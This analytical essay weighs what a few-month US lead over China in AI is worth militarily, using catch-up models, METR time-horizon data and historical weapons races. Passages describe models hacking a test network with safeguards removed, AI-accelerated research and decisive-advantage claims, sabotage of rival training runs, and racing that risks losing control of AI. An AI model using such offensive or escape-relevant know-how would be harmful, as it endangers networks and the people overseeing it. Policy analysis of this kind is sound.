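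A company that wants army contracts has reason to exaggerate what its product does, and a military academic has reason to publish. The procurement requests that the Georgetown researchers studied are better evidence because they come from officers who intend to spend money, but they don't show regular use either. The most capable Chinese systems are probably secret, so the public record could overstate or understate China's capabilities.

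The record shows that China's lag in military AI can be quite different from its lag in civilian AI. OpenAI took almost seven months to launch ChatGPT on the Pentagon's site after announcing that it would, which is as long as most estimates of China's lag in civilian models. If the Chinese army adapts models faster than that, it could be using a comparable tool first, even though an American company invented it. If it is slower, as Chinese defence experts' complaints about data and networks suggest it may be, the American lead in military use is longer than the lead in developing models.

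## What a lead of a few months is worth

A follower can copy everything the leader does and still stay behind, because the leader keeps innovating. How far behind depends on how fast the leader innovates and how fast its technology leaks. Either faster innovation or slower leaks can double the leader's advantage in capability, but slower leaks lengthen the time a rival takes to catch up with any one advance, while faster innovation shortens it.

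### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why educated farmers and managers adopt new methods sooner. Their equations also describe a country that copies a more advanced one. The leader's capability, T, grows at a steady rate g. The follower's capability, A, grows in proportion to the gap between the two, and φ stands for how easily the technology leaks:

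growth of T per year = g × T

growth of A per year = φ × (T − A).

A follower close behind has little left to copy and slows down, while one far behind has plenty to copy and speeds up. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the leader and stays at a constant ratio to it. Its yearly growth is then g × A, and setting that equal to φ × (T − A) gives the ratio. The lag is how long the leader takes to grow by that ratio:

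T ÷ A = 1 + g ÷ φ

lag = ln(1 + g ÷ φ) ÷ g.

Suppose that g is 1 per year and φ is 2 per year. The leader's capability then doubles every 8.3 months, and the follower would halve the gap in 4.2 months if the leader stopped improving. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but they imply a lag of 4.9 months, which is within the range of recent estimates for Chinese models.

| Case | g | φ | Ratio of capability | Lag in months |
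|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Leader innovates twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Technology leaks half as fast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Innovation and leak both twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Doubling the rate of innovation raises the ratio to 2 but shortens the lag a little. Halving the leak also raises the ratio to 2, and it lengthens the lag to more than eight months. A government that only wants to be stronger than its rival can do either. A government that wants time to repair its networks or test a model before its rival has an equal one should slow the leak.

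The last row assumes Arbel and Tokson are right that a leader's speed also helps its rivals. If leaks speed up as much as innovation does, the leader gains no relative capability, and each advance reaches the rival in half the time.

The earlier examples of acceleration assumed that the follower's delay stayed the same. Nelson and Phelps also considered this assumption but found it unreasonable, because followers have more reason to hurry when the techniques they lack are more profitable.

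Their preferred version also assumes that the follower only copies, whereas Chinese companies invent methods of their own. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds the follower's own innovation, which replaces g in the ratio with the difference between the two countries' rates of innovation. If the follower in the first row also grew by 0.5 a year through its own research, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the lag to 2.7 months.

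φ is also fixed in the model. In practice, governments can change it, for example through chip controls, and it may fall on its own as the gap widens, because a follower may lack the equipment or skills to use very advanced work. Benhabib and Spiegel tested a version in which φ falls as the gap widens, using the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and it fitted the data better than the version with a fixed φ. In this version copying has a maximum speed, and a follower falls further and further behind a leader who advances faster than that. They identified 27 countries that had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up, and 22 of them did fall further behind the United States.

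China is far better able to copy technology than countries whose adults averaged less than two years of school. But if there is any limit to how fast a country can copy, a large enough acceleration could make American AI improve faster than even a capable follower could match. People who expect a lead of months to become decisive are in effect assuming that this will happen.

Some of the leader's discoveries help both sides. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines methods that let developers train the same model with fewer chips. More developers can then afford that model, but the leader can apply the same methods to its larger stock of chips and build a better one. So the leader may stay just as far ahead while more people gain access to a given dangerous capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the biggest developers to encounter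 new dangers first, which gives them some time to prepare defences.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

The lag compares models, and each army still has to field them. For any one capability,

battlefield lead = lag + rival's fielding time − own fielding time.

In a hypothetical example, an American company is five months ahead of its Chinese competitor. The Pentagon takes 14 months to field the new model, and the Chinese army takes eight to field its equivalent. The American lead on the battlefield is 5 + 8 − 14 = −1 months, so Chinese units have the capability a month before American ones do. If the Pentagon also took eight months, American units would have it five months before Chinese ones.

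Each month the Pentagon cuts from its fielding time adds a month to its battlefield lead, whereas halving the leak in the worked example added only 3.4 months. That favours the advocates of speed, provided that a system fielded six months sooner works just as well. But calculating the lead requires knowing China's fielding time, which nobody outside China knows with any confidence, so the Pentagon cannot tell whether it has a battlefield lead.

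### How much better the leader's model is

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models' *time horizons* were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The doubling rate provides a way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability.

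At that pace, a four-month lead equals 1.1 doublings, which makes the leader's time horizon 2.2 times as long as the follower's. A seven-month lead equals 1.9 doublings and makes it 3.8 times as long. METR's longest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours, so a model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12.5 hours, and one seven months behind would manage tasks of about seven hours.

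The doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but one plausible error in the human times could more than double or halve the time horizons. A 10 percent change in the doubling time would put the seven-month ratio between 3.4 and 4.5.

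It is less clear what a ratio of four means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The measure also favours work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The ratio is therefore a better guide to hacking, where an attack either works or fails, than to planning a military campaign.

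In hacking, a few months can separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

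AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A military network with alert defenders would be harder to break into. Even so, the result shows why a ratio of two or four can understate a lead. When a task requires a minimum level of ability, even a small lead can mean that only one country is able to do it.

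A lead that depends on secret knowledge is less secure, because the rival may discover the same thing independently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

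Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that several laboratories will find the same things once models are good enough. The announcement also showed everyone else that there was something to find, much as o1's release did for reasoning models. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind would make the discovery by early July 2027 at the latest, if its models followed the same path. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027. A seven-month lead is therefore about enough for two rich and well-informed companies to protect themselves, but probably too short for most hospitals, banks and government offices.

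For a spy agency, the same few months could be worth more. Intelligence services can record encrypted messages they cannot yet read. If a new weakness lets them decrypt old recordings, changing the cryptography later won't protect those messages. It is unknown whether the weaknesses found in 2026 allow this, but in general the advantage in cyber operations that Danzig calls "perishable" can give the first mover secrets it keeps permanently.

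### From months to a decisive advantage

None of this would let the United States dominate China. The claim that AI could let it do so assumes a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate rivals before they catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "decisive strategic advantage", one sufficient for "complete world domination".

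Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner thought this would give the leader a decisive military advantage, and he wanted the American government to make sure it got there first. Mateusz, who analysed such arguments for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, credits this essay and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with popularising the case for a race. After these essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

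In 2024 this kind of recursive self-improvement was a forecast. By 2026 many of the people building AI systems thought it was near. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it down.

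The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the team reached its conclusions.

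Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies about a tenfold increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability grows through more chips and better methods. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work, so the work must increase four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

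Each step in this chain is uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges, and the equal weights for work and chips are a simplifying assumption. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Arbel and Tokson may still be right that returns will soon diminish, but they can no longer cite a lack of evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

The effect of such an acceleration on the lead depends mostly on how copying responds. Suppose the leader in the worked example starts to innovate ten times as fast and the follower never automates its own research. If the copying rate φ stays at 2, the leader ends up 6 times as capable as the follower, and the lag shrinks to about two months. If the lag stays at 4.9 months instead, the leader becomes 58 times as capable. If copying has a top speed, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's version, the follower keeps falling further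 behind. A sixfold advantage that lasts two months is a much weaker basis for dominating a great power than either alternative, and there is no evidence yet on which of the three to expect.

The follower will probably automate its research too. If it starts five months after the leader and has the chips, it goes through the same acceleration five months later. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on what the leader can do in those months. New missiles or submarines take years to build and test, no matter how good their designers are. A decisive advantage within months would have to come almost entirely from software, such as attacks on the rival's networks, or from weapons the leader already owned.

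### Why nuclear forces are hard to overcome

Dominating China would also mean overcoming its nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubted that AI could do this, and the political scientist James Fearon makes the case in more detail in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that even very advanced AI could not provide a first strike that reliably destroys a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against the weapons that survive. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off any network and find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

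The attacker also has to succeed almost completely. Suppose an enemy has 100 nuclear weapons and a surprise attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The attacker would probably face at least one nuclear explosion in its own territory. If the chance of destroying each weapon were 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city.

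This calculation assumes that the weapons survive or fail independently. An attack on the command system, where a software lead might help most, could disable many of them at once, or it could fail against all of them. No leader could know which would happen, and it seems unlikely that any would risk several cities on untested software. Fearon's reply is therefore convincing as long as China keeps some weapons that can operate without a vulnerable network. It applies less to advantages short of disarmament, such as winning a limited war at sea in which neither side uses nuclear weapons.

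Mateusz argues more generally that being much stronger is not enough to impose one's will, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These cases are weaker support because the United States failed at setting up the governments it wanted, while a state seeking a decisive advantage might only want to destroy its rival's data centres and weapons. That is much easier than governing the country afterwards.

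### Whether a rival would wait

The central argument of *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence also give a rival reason to stop the leader. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, the country that is behind faces permanent subordination and may prefer to attack while it still can.

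According to Mateusz's summary, two further dangers follow from the same assumptions. If everything depends on finishing first, both countries will neglect safety and may lose control of what they build. If the winner keeps control, whoever runs the project will have enough power to threaten the democracy at home that American advocates of racing say they want to protect.

The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, but many advocates of staying ahead do not hold both. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage, like the lead in stealth aircraft, has no reason to think China would start a war over it. Even if the advantage would be decisive, an attack may not be China's best choice, since attacking a nuclear-armed United States could bring immediate ruin. Stealing the model or slowing the American project by quieter means would be less dangerous.

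In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect this kind of response. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers already deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each can sabotage the others' projects. A state might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

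Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so a government only has to notice that its cities have been hit, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires it to recognise a rival's critical project in time to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. Spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a breakthrough in methods. They may also mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance and prompt an unnecessary attack.

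Fast self-improvement would make the problem worse. If the critical period lasts two months, as in one of the cases above, a government has to detect the project, agree on what it has seen and carry out an attack within weeks. Even then, sabotage only delays a project whose staff know how to repeat their work and whose weights are stored in several places. The government might have to repeat the sabotage indefinitely, risking war each time.

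Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, says a country that wants to avoid such attacks can protect its laboratories, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing some of the technology. A threat to retaliate is hard to make credible when the victim of a cyberattack may not know who did it. This makes covert sabotage more attractive to a worried rival, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that a country close to a decisive advantage should expect it. Mueller adds that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. A false rumour of a breakthrough could therefore trigger an attack, while a real breakthrough that nobody believed in would go unchallenged.

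### Spending the lead on safety

A country can also use its lead to go more slowly. If a rival is six months behind, the leader can spend some of those months making its models safer and still finish first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow capability growth so that measures against the risks can keep up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of the lead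 over China. But OpenAI and Google can carry on in the meantime, so the delay mostly sets back Anthropic, and the overall American lead may hardly change.

The same fact limits the benefit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is plausible for a single delay at one company that is continuing its smaller-scale research. But the estimate covers only timing. If the six weeks make the weights harder to steal, they also help Anthropic keep its lead, whether or not they slow anyone down.

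Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposed for AI companies would delay it by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is still larger than the effect of the training delay, probably because the wait applies to every new model.

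Amodei has written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the US lead over China at six to 12 months most of the time, so the United States could not slow down alone for that long without letting China catch up. Anthropic's plan for chip controls aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be just enough for that delay. On this view, restricting China's access to technology and developing AI cautiously are parts of one policy, because slowing the leak of technology provides the time that safety research needs. But this would use the whole lead for safety and leave none for military advantage.

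A long lead would also make it easier to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners could decide who wins. A state well ahead may choose to pause if it fears catastrophe enough, but its rival may then race to overtake it unless it is equally afraid. The 15 percent is a rough estimate based on surveys in which experts disagree widely, so the model is more useful for showing how a lead changes the incentives than for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

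Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even a two-year lead would be too short. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. A longer lead would still help in that case, because it would let American companies go more slowly.

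## What past technological leads bought

No two great powers have fought each other with advanced AI, so estimates of what an AI lead is worth rest mostly on models and forecasts. For older weapons, there is historical evidence. In five well-known cases, one country took the lead with a new weapon, and historians know roughly how long it stayed ahead, why it kept or lost its lead, and what it gained.

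### HMS Dreadnought

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Navies soon compared themselves by how many ships of this type they had, so Britain's fleet of older battleships, by far the largest, counted for less. Contemporaries and later historians criticised Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the ship through, for throwing away this advantage, according to 1914-1918-online.

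Britain's technical lead in dreadnoughts lasted about two years. Germany launched four in 1908, and by the end of 1909 Britain had launched eight and Germany seven, according to yearly counts by History Learning Site. Those counts leave out battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour, but they show that Britain's comfortable superiority had nearly become a tie.

Britain then outbuilt Germany. After a public scare about German shipbuilding in 1909, the Liberal government raised taxes, which set off a constitutional crisis, and ordered many more ships. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, or 45 to 26 with those still under construction. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, had aimed for two large German ships to every three British ones but ended up with about 1.7. He thought the two-to-three ratio would give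 Germany a fighting chance in the North Sea and make Britain accept it as an equal world power.

On one reading, racing worked for Britain. Dirk Bönker writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, because Germany could not raise enough money, and that clear-headed people in both countries saw this at the time. The Royal Navy entered the First World War strong enough to blockade Germany. On another reading, Britain spent heavily to regain the superiority it started with, and made an enemy of Germany. Bönker does not think the race caused the war, but he thinks it left less room for diplomacy.

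*Dreadnought* gave Britain only a two-year lead. Britain's further advantage came from its shipyards and tax revenue, which would have helped just as much in a race to build the older type of battleship. Yet Britain could hardly have protected its old fleet by not building *Dreadnought*, since American and Japanese designers were already working on similarly armed ships.

Historians disagree about how much Germany concerned British planners. Bönker writes that they were more concerned with France and Russia until well after 1906. According to the naval history blog Navy General Board, some historians also doubt that Fisher wanted to revolutionize battleships. If they are right, Britain started this arms race without intending to.

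### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Some of the people closest to the project, including Franck and colleagues, had expected the monopoly to be short. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, advised the secretary of war in 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

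Most later forecasters expected the American atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects predictions that range from two years to never. In September 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years to build a bomb, and in November he raised that to 15 to 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. In 1948, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Gordin notes that "five years" stayed popular throughout because people counted from whatever day they were speaking. Some forecasters also took having the bomb to mean understanding the physics, while others meant a first test or a usable stockpile.

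Groves knew more secrets than anyone, but his estimate of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb was further off than the physicists' estimates. He saw the bomb as an industrial problem. According to War on the Rocks, one industrialist had estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a plant like the American one for producing bomb material, and Groves wrote in 1948 that even with the "complete blueprints" it could not have built a bomb in under a decade. Groves also knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

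Gordin says that a shortage of uranium and ruined industry did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported to President Truman that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" the summer before. But Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would spend only what a normal government could afford. Stalin put the bomb ahead of the needs of a very poor population and took whole factories from Eastern Europe.

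American analysts also had evidence that their uranium chokepoint was failing, but they discounted it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union did not have the ore, and the analysts believed the surveys. Soviet miners were already digging poor but usable ore in the Urals. Estimates of China's chip supply based on what export rules allow could be wrong in the same way.

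Spies helped the Soviet bomb project a good deal. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the project's first bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. But the project lacked uranium, which a stolen design could not supply, so espionage probably saved less time than the closeness of the copy suggests. Steury points out that the Soviets also had an advantage that required no spying, because after Hiroshima their scientists knew for certain that a bomb would work.

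The United States appears to have gained little from its nuclear monopoly. While it lasted, communist governments took power across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mocked Americans for relying on the secret of the bomb, which he said was no longer a secret. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from invading Western Europe, but CIA analysts thought at the time that he was unlikely to try. The monopoly may also have made it easier for the United States to cut its armed forces by about 85 percent by 1947.

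The United States' numerical lead in nuclear weapons lasted longer than its monopoly on them. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, writes that the United States had a significant advantage in deliverable nuclear weapons for much of the 1950s, and that this made its threats more believable. As with the battleships, greater production capacity gave the leader a longer advantage than being first did.

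### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, and its designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, some American scientists wanted a crash programme to build one. That October, the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against it. Most members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

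Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, although nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The design American scientists had in mind turned out not to work. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses fusion fuel in a separate stage.

| Date | Test | Country | Yield in megatons | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
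| November 1952 | Mike | United States | Over 10 | Two-stage, about 80 tons, not a usable weapon |
| August 1953 | Sloika | Soviet Union | 0.4 | Single-stage, small enough for a bomber |
| March 1954 | Bravo | United States | 15 | Two-stage, adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | RDS-37 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | Two-stage, small enough for a bomber |

The United States tested its first two-stage thermonuclear device, Mike, three years before the Soviet Union tested its own, RDS-37. However, no aircraft could carry Mike, and RDS-37 came only about 21 months after the American Bravo test. The Soviet Union was also first to test a thermonuclear bomb that a bomber could deliver, the Sloika, though American experts have usually denied that it was a true hydrogen bomb.

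Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later worked through what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In the worst case he found plausible, Soviet scientists would have tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. The United States would have started a crash programme after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953, with much better computers than it had in 1950. It would have reached the two-stage design at almost the same time as the Soviet Union, between September 1955 and April 1956, and would still have had far more atomic bombs, including one with a yield of 500 kilotons. York thought it more likely that Soviet scientists would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they could not have learned from an American test that a better design existed.

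Defenders of Truman's decision reply that Soviet work was already under way, and archival evidence supports them. Wellerstein and Geist show that by 1949 Soviet physicists had written down two of the main ideas in the Sloika, its layers and its fuel. American restraint would not have stopped them, but York's argument already allows for this, because the Soviet programme goes ahead in both of his cases.

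How much Soviet designers learned from Mike remains in dispute. Research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that the fallout may have revealed the essential secret, strong compression of the fuel. Wellerstein and Geist think that experience with the Sloika may have led Soviet designers to the two-stage bomb. If so, York's worst case, in which the United States comes second by at most five months, is the realistic one, and the case he thought more likely is too hopeful.

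Five months would have made little military difference, because a country needs several years to build a large number of weapons after its first test. The political effect is harder to judge. American allies had just had one shock in 1949, and a hydrogen bomb that only Moscow had might have frightened them badly, even if briefly.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the 1960s American engineers found a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The device, called a multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), added warheads cheaply without adding missiles, and it could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

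Putting several warheads on each missile also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose that two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker can fire everything and destroy only half of the enemy's missiles. If every missile has ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

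The United States tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Soviet government approved its own in 1969 and began to deploy them on land in 1974 or 1975, depending on the source. It did not deploy them on submarines until 1977 because Soviet engineers were slow to make small, light warheads, as Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin explain in a study for the Stimson Center. The American lead was therefore four or five years on land and about seven at sea.

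On land, the Soviet Union gained more from multiple-warhead missiles than the United States, which had invented them. Soviet missiles were bigger, and the new ones carried four to ten warheads each, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), American land-based missiles had about 2,200 warheads in the mid-1970s. By 1978–79, the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 on its multiple-warhead missiles alone. American commentators began to warn that the Soviet Union could destroy 90 percent of American missile silos with 210 of its 1,400 missiles.

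Officials had foreseen this. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pointed out in January 1968 that accurate MIRVs on the largest Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. In 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator, urged President Nixon to propose a halt to MIRV tests, which satellites and radar could have monitored. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts from American archives that Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, advised Nixon against it. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs, at least for the five years of the arms agreement he had just negotiated. He was right about the total, because the United States had many more warheads on submarines, but that lead did not protect the missiles in silos.

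In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had weighed "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully four or five years earlier. Arms Control Wonk (2016) says this and similar regrets lacked candour. That seems fair, given how many people had raised the problem with the White House at the time.

The danger to American silos was smaller than it looked, though. Podvig found Soviet test records in the papers of a Soviet official. American intelligence had estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres, which would make the missiles much less likely to destroy a hardened silo. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. In the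 meantime, the United States had started new missile programs, partly in response to a threat that did not yet exist.

The United States arguably still came out ahead. American missiles became accurate sooner, and the Soviet Union kept a much larger share of its warheads in silos. Two State Department officials calculated in 1976 that the planned MX missile would let an American first strike destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads. They meant this as a warning, because a government whose weapons are that vulnerable has reason to fire early. But the threat also drove the Soviet Union to build mobile missiles, which cost far more to deploy and maintain. Whether that counts as a gain depends on whether the purpose was to strain the Soviet budget or to make the United States safe.

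### Precision weapons and stealth

The second offset produced the longest lead of the five. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States developed guided bombs and missiles, aircraft that radar could barely detect, better sensors, and networks to connect them. These technologies were meant to stop a Soviet tank offensive without nuclear weapons. Their first large test came in 1991 against Iraq, whose army followed the Soviet model. After weeks of bombing, coalition ground forces drove it out of Kuwait in 100 hours with very few losses.

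Lockheed engineers shaped the first stealth aircraft, the F-117, using mathematics that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962, so the underlying science was not an American secret. The F-117 entered service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service 34 years later, in 2017. For much of that time, China could also have studied wreckage from an F-117 that Serbian forces shot down in 1999.

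The delay came from the years of trial and error it took to turn the theory into a working aircraft, as Gilli and Gilli found with fighter jets generally. Precision strike has a further difficulty. Someone has to find the target, pass on its position, get an aircraft or missile within range and guide the weapon in, all before the target moves. A rival that buys or copies the technology for one step gains little until it has the rest and has trained people to use it all together.

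Rivals responded before they could copy all of these technologies. Lin describes how China adapted them to a narrower purpose, keeping American ships and aircraft away from its coast, while Russia came to rely more on nuclear weapons, and Iran and North Korea on missiles and cyber operations. Because a country can sink an aircraft carrier without being able to build one, the United States kept its lead in the original way of fighting longer than it kept the military superiority that lead had given it.

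Analysts still disagree about how much the weapons themselves contributed to the 1991 victory, since Iraqi units were also badly trained and badly led. In 2003 the same methods, by then more mature, quickly defeated Iraq's regular army, but as Lin says, they could not produce a stable country afterwards.

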